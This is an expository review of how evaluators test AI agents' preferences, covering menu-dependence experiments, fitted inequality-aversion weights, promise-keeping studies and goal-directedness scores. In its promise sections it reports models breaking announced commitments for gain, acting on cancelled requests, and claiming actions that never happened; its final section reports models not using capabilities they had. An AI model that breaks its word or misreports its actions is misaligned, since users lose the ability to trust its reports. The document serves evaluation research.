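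A rule and a compromise effect can produce the same choices. Suppose an agent needs access to a company's database. Offered read-only or editing access, it takes read-only. When administrator access is also available, it takes editing access. It could be following the cake guest's rule, taking as much access as it can without ever taking the highest level on offer. Or it could be showing a compromise effect, favouring the middle option. The choices violate α either way, but a security team would feel very differently about the two explanations. Offering five levels of access would distinguish them, because an agent following the rule would take the fourth level and one favouring the middle would take the third.

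### Experiments with added options

Recent experiments mostly measure changes in choice probabilities and test a stricter condition than α, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on offer.

A sensible chooser can violate the rule that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time, and the company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. We would expect them to keep driving half the time and to take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car against the blue bus have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, though the commuter feels the same about cars and buses. A closer counterpart to α is regularity, which requires only that adding an option never makes another option more likely to be chosen. The commuter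 meets this condition, but a shopper who falls for a decoy does not.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a test of independence on twelve models. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, and the researchers then added a third with a lower expected return and higher risk than either. They scored each comparison as 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds between the original two changed in either direction. No change scores 1, and a threefold change scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 corresponds to about a fifteenfold change in the odds.

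But a model whose odds go from 15,000:1 to 1,000:1 will almost always make the same choice. Gemma 4 31B also responded most sharply to differences in return and risk, and Llama 3.1 8B responded least, so part of the gap between their scores may reflect how strongly each model responds in general. The paper concludes that the models' order of preference was fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not, and that this instability shows up in their choices only when they are nearly indifferent between options. The test couldn't detect the attraction effect, which needs a decoy that is worse than only one of the original options.

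*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) includes a direct test for reversals. Llama 3 models judged responses A and B alongside response C, then with response D in place of C. The researchers recorded a violation only if the preference between A and B reversed.

The most thorough recent test is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026). It studied Jev, an online model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, unlike a chatbot. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to Jev. Its main task was to sort short messages, such as bank customers' queries, into categories. For each message, the researchers took the correct category and the strongest incorrect one, added a third option, and measured how the odds between the original two changed. They varied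 the order of the options and repeated the questions so that they could subtract Jev's run-to-run variation from the change in odds.

| Added option | Typical factor by which the odds changed | Bank queries whose top choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 1.2–1.3 | 5–6% |
| Category similar to the right one | 1.3–1.4 | 5–6% |
| Category similar to the wrong rival | 1.3–1.4 | 5–6% |
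| Paraphrase of the wrong rival | 1.5–1.7 | 15% |

The factors come only from messages where both original options had a real chance of being chosen, while the percentages cover all the bank queries. A factor of 1.2 would raise a 50% chance to about 55%.

The first row is the best evidence that Jev violates α. Unrelated topics received at most 0.1% of the probability, so when the top choice changed, it almost certainly moved from one original option to the other. But some of these changes will be ordinary variation, because two identical calls to Jev typically give different probabilities. The 15% in the last row is harder to interpret, because switching to the paraphrase itself wouldn't violate α.

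Adding a category similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, just as adding a red bus takes passengers mainly from the blue one. This moved the odds towards the right answer by about 10%. Rajput and colleagues therefore conclude that Jev doesn't show the attraction effect, but their test doesn't closely match the brands experiment, because the added category was similar to an existing one, not plainly inferior to it.

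Adding the paraphrase lowered the average probability of the right answer only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas under strict independence it would have fallen to about 0.49. The rival's average probability fell from about 0.34 to 0.24. These averages violate independence because the odds between the two original options changed a lot, but they don't violate regularity because neither option became more likely.

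Longer lists had larger effects. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the message, the odds typically changed by a factor of almost 3, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all of the dependence, but picking the highest-scoring option then gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the options evidently helped Jev, so an evaluator shouldn't treat all menu dependence as error.

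They also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small language model, by listing the options in its prompt and measuring the probability it gave each one. Adding one option typically changed the model's odds by a factor of 2 to 3. Evaluators usually list options in the prompt too, but a small model that wasn't trained as an assistant may be a poor guide to the agents they test.

### Telling the causes apart

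No rule of conduct makes a news topic relevant to a bank customer's query, so Jev wasn't behaving like the guest with the apple. Information from the other categories on the list could explain some of the other changes. For example, a category for delivery estimates might narrow the meaning of a category for cards that haven't arrived. But an unrelated news topic provides hardly any such information and still changed the odds, so at least part of the effect seems to depend simply on what is on the list. Neither this experiment nor the one with portfolios could have detected a model following a rule of conduct, because neither included a situation in which such a rule would matter.

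A better test would use menus for which a rule, a piece of information and a decoy lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has a job to run on a shared group of computers, and can either wait or take a free slot. It waits when only slot 1 is free, but takes slot 1 when a slower slot 2 is free as well. It may be leaving the last slot for other users. It may treat a single free slot as a sign that the system is overloaded and its job will fail. Or slot 1 may appeal to it only next to a worse one. The evaluator can then change one fact at a time:

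| Situation | Leaves the last slot for others | Fears an overloaded system | Swayed by a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only slot 1 is free | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Slot 1 and a slower slot 2 are free | Takes slot 1 | Takes slot 1 | Takes slot 1 |
| Slot 2 is on the list but crashes every job | Waits | Waits | Takes slot 1 |
| Only slot 1 is free, and the job is sure to finish | Waits | Takes slot 1 | Waits |
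| Only slot 1 is free, and nobody else needs it | Takes slot 1 | Waits | Waits |

The last two rows are the most informative, because each removes one agent's reason for waiting without changing the menu. The third row is less informative, because a slot that crashes every job may be too obviously useless to work as a decoy. An agent that waits there could still be swayed by a slot that is only slightly worse. The evaluator should also try several speeds for slot 2, telling the agent each time that another user is about to take slot 2. An agent that is leaving the last slot for others should then wait at every speed, while one swayed by a worse option should take slot 1 at only some speeds.

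## Testing agents for sympathy and commitment

An evaluator can't observe an AI agent's motives, so to test for sympathy or commitment, the evaluator changes something that would affect the agent's choices under only one of these motives, then checks whether the choices change. Economists who study people often start by adding terms for other people's payoffs to the utility function and estimating the weights that best explain the choices. Researchers have applied this method to language models. Others have made an agent give up more to help, or have given it a promise to keep that it could gain by breaking.

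### Adding other people to the utility function

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about their own payoff but also dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead:

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

The weight α applies when the other person has more, and β when the agent has more. Economists call them envy and guilt, although an agent can fit the formula without feeling anything. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier to illustrate Sen's argument, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves its partner with nothing. If β is 0.5, that outcome is worth 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the agent, less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation.

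The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a different kind of term, based on Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Their agent gives a weight of 1 − κ to the payoff it expects and κ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. If κ is 0.6 and mutual defection has a payoff of 1, defecting on a cooperator is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, while cooperating is worth 3.

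The next table compares these two agents with one that keeps mutual promises. The numbers in brackets are the values of cooperating and defecting, with the envy weight set to zero.

| Situation | Guilt weight of 0.5 | Kantian weight of 0.6 | Keeps mutual promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner keeps the promise and cooperates | Cooperates (3, 2.5) | Cooperates (3, 2.6) | Cooperates |
| Partner breaks the promise and defects | Defects (0, 1) | Cooperates (1.8, 1) | Defects |
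| Partner cancels the promise but still cooperates | Cooperates (3, 2.5) | Cooperates (3, 2.6) | Defects |

An agent with a guilt weight can cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, unlike an agent that gives its partner's payoff a single fixed weight. This pattern is therefore not evidence that a promise matters to the agent. Cancelling the promise still distinguishes an agent to which the promise matters from one that only has a guilt weight.

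The Kantian term is closer than the guilt term to Sen's idea of commitment, because it represents a principle and doesn't include the partner's payoff. But it represents only one principle, which takes no account of promises.

### Fitting the weights to GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated all three weights for GPT-4o from its choices in three games. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw the first player's choice before moving. In a trust game, the first player could invest money, and the second could then return some of the proceeds or keep them all. In an ultimatum game, the first player proposed a split, which the second could refuse at a cost to both. GPT-4o played each game with six sets of payoffs in 50 sessions. The figures for people come from an earlier study of 112 participants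 that used the same games and formula.

| Player | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian (κ) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o after self-interest training | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| GPT-4o after Kantian training | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

A higher noise value means that choices follow the formula less closely.

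The difference in guilt weights can change what a second player does after their partner has cooperated. In one set of payoffs, cooperating gives both players 45, while defecting gives the second player 90 and the partner 10. If we ignore the Kantian term, GPT-4o's guilt weight makes defecting worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2, so it should cooperate. People's weight makes defecting worth 70.8, so they should defect. In this situation, GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time and people 15%.

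However, GPT-4o cooperated with cooperators at least 90% of the time under all six sets of payoffs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rule of cooperating with anyone who has cooperated would produce the same choices. A larger payoff for defecting would help to distinguish such a rule from a guilt weight. Suppose cooperating gave both players 30, and defecting gave the agent 100 and its partner 10. An agent with a guilt weight of 0.61 would value defecting at 45.1 and so should defect, but one following the rule would still cooperate.

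The researchers also trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked solutions to the sequential prisoner's dilemma. One version's solutions maximised its own payoff, which corresponds to zero weights on envy, guilt and Kantian concern. The other's used a Kantian weight of 0.5 and zero for envy and guilt. The two versions are a useful check on the method because their intended utility functions are known, which is seldom the case when evaluating an agent. The Kantian version's estimated Kantian weight was fairly close to the intended value, at 0.41, but its estimated guilt weight was 0.44 instead of zero. The self-interested version's estimated weights for guilt and Kantian concern were both positive, and its Kantian weight was higher than the original model's.

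One reason is that the training only partly worked. In one ultimatum game, the second player got 15 points for accepting an unequal split and 10 for refusing it, yet the version trained to be self-interested refused in all 50 sessions. Another reason is that if an agent expects its partner to act exactly as it does, its expected payoff equals the payoff it would get if its partner copied it, so the weights it gives to the two can't be estimated separately from its choices. Lu and colleagues call their estimates "pseudo-true values", meaning the values that best describe the choices if the formula is correct. A guilt weight of 0.61 therefore summarises how GPT-4o played, but doesn't establish that it dislikes being ahead.

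### Fair offers that depend on the role

The dictator game is simpler and removes some possible motives. Player A divides a sum of money and Player B can't punish a low offer, so a self-interested Player A gives nothing. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this game to ten open-weight models, and most offered close to half.

Several models' offers depended heavily on their role. The researchers estimate that Llama 4 Scout recommended giving away about 1% when advising Player A, but offered about 46% when addressed as the player. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended about 1% as an adviser and offered 16% as the player. It offered 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then told it to act as Player A. Phi 4 stayed near half in every version, and Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

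A model isn't necessarily inconsistent if it recommends one offer as an adviser and makes another as a player. An adviser works for Player A, and a generous person might not tell a client to give away half their money. But Mistral Small 3.1 was deciding for itself both times, when it offered 16% and when it offered 44%, and only the way the prompt introduced the role had changed.

Cook and colleagues also hid the social context, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange, and the models' choices became more self-interested. An agent that cares about Player B's payoff should care about it however the task is described. But if the new wording makes it hard to tell that someone else loses money, the agent may still have cared about others without realising that anyone was affected. A fairer test would state the other person's loss in both versions and change only the name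 of the task.

The models' explanations suggest that a generous offer can also come from a mistake about the rules, or from inaccurate recall of an experiment, without any concern for Player B. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of around 40–50%. That is a reason to be generous in an ultimatum game, where a refusal would cost Player A money, but in this version of the dictator game a refusal would have given Player A the whole sum.

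The researchers fitted the envy and guilt formula to the offers, using α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the usual letters. When Player A is ahead, giving away one more dollar costs it a dollar but narrows the gap by two. Player A should give half if its guilt weight is above 0.5, and nothing if the weight is lower. For the models that shared, the estimated guilt weights range from about 1.5 to 3.7, compared with an average of 0.42 in a review of experiments on people. Oddly, a weight above 1 implies that the agent would destroy some of its own money just to reduce its lead.

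Offers in the dictator game can't establish that a model's guilt weight is high enough for it to burn money. The published formula also includes a noise term, and different combinations of weights and noise predict exactly the same offers. For example, a guilt weight of 1.5, an envy weight of 1 and noise of 0.3 make the same predictions as a guilt weight of 1, an envy weight of 0.25 and noise of 0.15. For most of these models, the offers do support a guilt weight above 0.5, which is higher than the human average, but they can't show how far above 0.5 it is. To find out whether a model would burn money, a researcher would have to give it that option.

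### Raising the cost of helping

An evaluator can make helping harder and harder until the agent stops, instead of fitting a formula to its choices. Animal researchers use a similar method when they increase the number of responses an animal has to make for each reward. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to test moral motives in AI agents. It compares two people who volunteer at a charity, one of whom only wants to impress a date and would probably leave if the date did.

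Their agents were small reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and are now mainly of historical interest. A tall agent and a short agent lived in a simple two-dimensional world with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent could reach all the fruit and eat either colour. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees, and often failed to grasp fruit even on low shrubs. The researchers recorded helping when the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

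To make helping require a greater sacrifice, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent could live well on red fruit alone, and it couldn't eat while crossing the desert. The desert was up to 15 squares wide in training and up to 20 in the tests.

The tall agent's reward at each step was

r′ = r − β × max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

where r is the reward for any fruit it has just eaten, and R_tall and R_short are running totals of what each agent has eaten. The totals fade over time, so a fruit from 27 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one. This is the guilt term from the Fehr–Schmidt formula. If the tall agent is ahead by 4, it loses 3 points a step with a β of 0.75, but only 1 point with a β of 0.25.

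Mao and colleagues set two criteria for saying that one agent acts more morally than another. The first agent must be less sensitive than the second to rising costs when it does something morally relevant, such as helping. It must also remain sensitive to costs when it does something morally neutral, because an agent that ignores every cost isn't showing special concern for others.

The researchers trained three tall agents, with the weight β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the one with the middle β, and the agent with the lowest β stopped helping. This fits the first criterion. The researchers didn't test the second, so they said they couldn't conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. They even doubted that the tall agents would behave differently if the short agent disappeared.

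A hypothetical example shows how much the second criterion matters. Suppose one agent will cross 16 squares of desert to help another agent and 15 to collect a useless pebble, while a second agent will cross 10 squares to help but only 2 for the pebble. The first agent will cross more desert to help, but it seems willing to cross desert for almost any reason. The second agent's helping is therefore better evidence of concern for the agent it helps.

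Mao and colleagues built concern for others into the reward. Their experiment shows that making agents give up more can separate strong concern from weak concern, but it can't separate sympathy from commitment because all three agents had the same kind of motive in different amounts. A tall agent could also reduce its penalty by eating less, which wouldn't help the short agent. Even an agent that met both criteria might be acting from very strong sympathy, or from a principle it would abandon only if following it required a large sacrifice.

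### Promises that it pays to break

A promise gives an agent a reason to act that doesn't depend on how much the act benefits anyone. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, kept to their public announcements in six games. Each model received its own announcement and those of the other players in its prompt, then chose its action in private. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

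An agent that ignored its announcements would also break them often. Three of the games had two possible actions and three had six, so an agent choosing at random would break about half of its announcements in the first three games and five sixths in the others, or about 67% on average. The models broke 56.6% of theirs, which is closer to 67% than to zero, so the overall rate is little help in telling whether they broke their promises for gain or ignored them.

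Results for single games, such as the public goods game, are more informative. In this game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and shares them equally, so in a group of three, each token a player contributes returns only half a token to that player. Contributing nothing therefore always maximises the player's payoff, whatever it announced. An agent that did this every time would break every announcement except zero, or about 83% of them. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B broke their announcements at this rate. Their choices are consistent with maximising their own payoff and giving the announcement no weight.

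Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in the public goods game. This could be commitment, or the model could have repeated the number in the prompt. The second explanation is plausible because the same model broke at least three quarters of its announcements in a game about whether to go to a crowded bar, where it answered "go" or "stay" instead of giving a number.

Shi and colleagues also classified broken announcements by who gained, assuming that the other players kept their word. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would hurt it. This suggests some concern for the group, although part of the gap may arise because different games offered different opportunities.

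The study's design limits what we can learn about commitment from these results. The prompts told the models to maximise their own payout, so a model that broke its announcement was following instructions. The researchers also assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That doesn't follow, since a person might ignore a promise someone else made in their name and still keep their own.

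Another language model rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. Most models showed little or no awareness of breaking their word in the majority of their explanations. The researchers infer that the models were mostly optimising without reflection rather than deceiving deliberately. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have left out the promise even if it affected the choice.

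### Who can cancel a promise

Cancelling a promise works as a test of commitment only if the agent remembers the promise and knows who is entitled to cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models often fail at one or the other.

They put an assistant in a team's chat channel. In one scenario, Alice asks it to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Someone then cancels the request, and later the agenda is ready. Only Alice, a person she names or someone the company's policy authorises can release the assistant from the promise. Neither a colleague nor Alice's manager can do so merely by asking. The researchers varied who cancelled because agents that work in different ways can behave identically in a single case:

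| Who cancels | Keeps track of the promise | Obeys the latest message | Never lets go | Forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Books | Books | Books | Doesn't book |
| Alice | Doesn't book | Doesn't book | Books | Doesn't book |
| A colleague | Books | Doesn't book | Books | Doesn't book |

The smaller models often carried out a task after it had been cancelled. With no stated policy, Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs in which the person it had promised cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then did the task a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake, but they dropped the task in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague cancelled it. Forgetting accounts for some of these cases, since the two models also dropped the task in 31% and 17% of runs when nobody had cancelled it.

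An evaluator who tested only Alice's cancellation would have concluded that the larger models handle promises perfectly. Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel raised the share of cases handled correctly from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The policy hardly affected how often Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises after a valid release, which suggests that this model's problem was losing track of the promise.

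Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a written record of their promises. With the record, Qwen3.5-9B acted on 6% of released promises, down from 67%. But without the policy, the models often recorded a colleague's cancellation as valid, and Qwen3.5-9B dropped many more promises still in force. The record and the policy worked best together. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

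These experiments test abilities that an agent needs before an evaluator can interpret a sacrifice it makes to keep its word. They don't test whether the assistant would make such a sacrifice, because it gave up nothing by booking a room.

### Promises an agent can't keep

An agent can also fail to keep a promise because it never had the means. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied replies such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. Four small open-weight models were given 293 requests that could prompt such replies. When the models had no tools and no information about how the system ran, 45.9% of their replies either promised something impossible or claimed to have done something that hadn't happened.

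The automated checker wrongly counted some honest refusals as failures. After allowing for this, the researchers put the failure rate at 31.5% or more. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, but it was also the judge. Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages cut their failure rate to 25%.

With a scheduling tool, the models could keep many of their promises, but they didn't always use it. Tang and colleagues found that 7.6% of the promises that needed a call to the tool came without one, even after excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details. An agent that misses a reminder may therefore have had no scheduler, or may have had one and not used it. Neither is evidence that it gave up a promise for something it wanted more. Before testing an agent's commitment, an evaluator should confirm that the agent can do what it promises.

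### Varying cost, benefit and promise together

None of these experiments independently varies how much the agent gives up to help, how much the other person benefits, and whether a promise binds the agent. Suppose an agent has an hour of computing time for its own job and is scored on how much of the job it finishes. A user on another team asks it to convert a file, and the agent promises to do so. The conversion would take either 2 or 10 minutes of the agent's time. It would save the user 20 minutes, or nothing if the user has already found a converted copy. In some versions, the user then releases the agent from its promise.

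The first of four simple hypothetical agents values each minute saved for the user at 0.4 of a minute of its own time, so saving the user 20 minutes is worth 8 minutes of its own. The second keeps its promises and otherwise works on its own job. The third values the user's time as the first does and also counts keeping a promise as worth 6 minutes. The fourth does whatever anyone asks.

| Agent's cost | User saves | Promise | Weighs benefits | Keeps promises | Does both | Always helps |
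|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 20 min | In force | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 10 min | 20 min | In force | Declines | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 2 min | 0 min | In force | Declines | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 10 min | 0 min | In force | Declines | Helps | Declines | Helps |
| 2 min | 20 min | Cancelled | Helps | Declines | Helps | Helps |
| 10 min | 20 min | Cancelled | Declines | Declines | Declines | Helps |
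| 2 min | 0 min | Cancelled | Declines | Declines | Declines | Helps |
| 10 min | 0 min | Cancelled | Declines | Declines | Declines | Helps |

The pattern in the "weighs benefits" column would show that the agent's choices depend on what the user gains. It wouldn't show sympathy in Sen's sense, which requires that the user's gain affects the agent's own welfare. An agent with the unselfish goal of saving people time would make the same choices, as would one trained to be useful when that takes little effort. Telling the agent that it will never learn whether the file helped would rule out the hope of good news as a motive, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other explanations.

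If the agent's choices follow the "keeps promises" column, the promise affects them independently of the payoffs. This is the best evidence of commitment in the table, but an agent that expects someone to punish broken promises would behave the same way. The evaluator could add versions in which nobody would find out about a broken promise. In another version, a colleague rather than the user should cancel the promise, to catch an agent that obeys the latest message. A third could present the same words as a different agent's promise. If the agent still acts as though it were bound, it may be responding to the words rather than to having made the promise itself.

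The agent that does both has a single utility function, as Hausman would expect, since a promise can count as one more feature of an outcome. The evaluator can check whether a promise really works like this by finding the highest cost at which the agent still helps:

| User saves | Highest cost, promise cancelled | Highest cost, promise in force | Same, if promises restrict the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
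| 0 min | 0 min | 6 min | 25 min |
| 10 min | 4 min | 10 min | 25 min |
| 20 min | 8 min | 14 min | 25 min |

For the agent that does both, a promise raises the limit by 6 minutes, however much the user gains. If a promise works more like a restriction, the user's gain should not affect the limit while the promise is in force. The last column shows such an agent, which breaks its promise only when keeping it would take more than 25 minutes. A utility function could describe this agent too, but it would need a separate rule for promises instead of a fixed bonus.

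An agent that helps in all eight cases may be very generous, or it may place no value on its computing time. The evaluator can use Mao and colleagues' second criterion to distinguish these possibilities, by offering the agent an optional task that takes the same amounts of time but benefits nobody, such as reformatting its own notes. If the agent spends 10 minutes on that as readily as on helping, it doesn't really value those minutes, and the evaluator needs to find a resource that it does conserve.

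The prompt shouldn't tell the agent to maximise its score or to keep its promises, because either instruction would make the experiment a test of obedience. The agent should also be free to ask whether the user still needs the file, and the evaluator should record asking as a separate response. When the user already has a copy, asking is probably the best response, and it shouldn't count as a broken promise.

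The test needs many runs because a model's answers vary. An evaluator needs about 80 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of helping from 80% to 60% when the user cancels the promise. The runs should also vary the task, the people and the wording of the promise, because an agent given the same story every time might be responding to a detail of that story.

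## Scoring an agent against a stated goal or role

An evaluator can set a standard in advance and score an agent against it. The standard may be a goal, such as building the tallest possible tower, or the requirements of a role, such as customer service. Unlike a test for sympathy or commitment, this method doesn't require the evaluator to work out which motive best explains the agent's choices. The evaluator also doesn't have to infer how the agent ranks outcomes, but does need a good reason for choosing the standard.

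### How well a goal predicts an agent's actions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts an agent's actions.

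In one example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The stated goal gives a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

A perfect cheese-seeker would never move away from the cheese, so one wrong turn would rule out describing the mouse as a perfect cheese-seeker. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider cheese-seekers at every level of success. For each level, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which lets them assume as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, this gives a logit model like Yamin and colleagues', in which each action's probability is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how closely behaviour follows the goal. When β is zero, the choice is random.

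The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

P(action) is the predicted probability of the action the agent took, and n is the number of available actions. Σ sums over the agent's decisions, E averages over its behaviour, and the logarithms are natural.

For the mouse, the best β is log 2, so e^β is 2 and e^(−β) is 0.5. The predicted chance of moving towards the cheese is then 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability of its moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

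Even a low score can add up to strong evidence over many decisions. After 100 moves like these, the full sequence would typically be more than 200 million times as probable under the cheese-seeking model as under random choice. The evaluator could be almost certain that the cheese affects the mouse's moves, even though the mouse still goes the wrong way a fifth of the time. The maximum score also grows with the number of options, from 0.69 for two actions to 2.30 for ten, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

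A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the agent's result is to be an accident. They also suggest a version that is negative when the agent does worse than chance, which most evaluators would probably prefer.

MEG assumes only that the evaluator can assign utilities to the outcomes that matter for the stated goal, not that the agent has a complete ranking of outcomes. It also assumes that the agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more utility. A MEG score doesn't show why an agent falls short. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse with only a mild interest in cheese could both score 0.19.

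### When the goal is unknown

An evaluator may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in a chosen set and take the highest score. In the mouse example, if utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three cases to try, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

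But searching for the best-fitting function means inferring a utility function again, and a flexible enough set of functions will include one that fits almost any behaviour, even that of Shah's twitching robot. A mouse that always moves right, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. If utility can depend on the direction of movement, though, a function that favours moving right predicts every move, and the mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let utility depend only on variables other than the agent's own actions, such as where the agent ends up. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

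The best-fitting goal can be wrong even with this restriction. The researchers tested their method in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent heads for a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. As the goal became easier to reach, the score for the true goal fell, because success was then weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true one did. An evaluator who trusted the fit would have thought the agent's goal was narrower than it was.

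The fit also doesn't distinguish an agent's final goal from a step toward it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are linked to a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. Suppose a warehouse robot can affect whether a customer receives a parcel only by getting the parcel onto the noon van. Its score for loading the van will be at least as high as its score for the delivery. This result helps an evaluator who can't wait for the delivery, but a high score for loading the van doesn't show that loading it is the robot's final goal.

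The scores also depend on which situations the agent meets. Two agents that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of a run in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A goal that predicts behaviour well in testing may therefore stop doing so after deployment.

### Whether a model does as well as it can

A model that performs badly may lack the ability to do better, or may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test a model's skill at each part of a task, estimate how well it could do the whole task with those skills, and compare this with how well it actually does:

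GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its skills allow, even if that isn't very well, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks take place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Measurements have a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and the prompt explicitly allows the model to take unlimited measurements.

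| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, despite distracting text and a 20% chance that each action goes wrong | As above, plus building a specified arrangement |
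| Combined | The same, without knowing the heights | All of these |

To estimate what a model could achieve in the information-gathering task, the researchers asked it only to work out the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 17 cm and the model's towers averaged 16.5 cm, the model would score (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. With five blocks, the best possible tower averages 17.5 cm, so the model could score 1 without building it every time.

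Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

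The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement did not come close to closing the gap.

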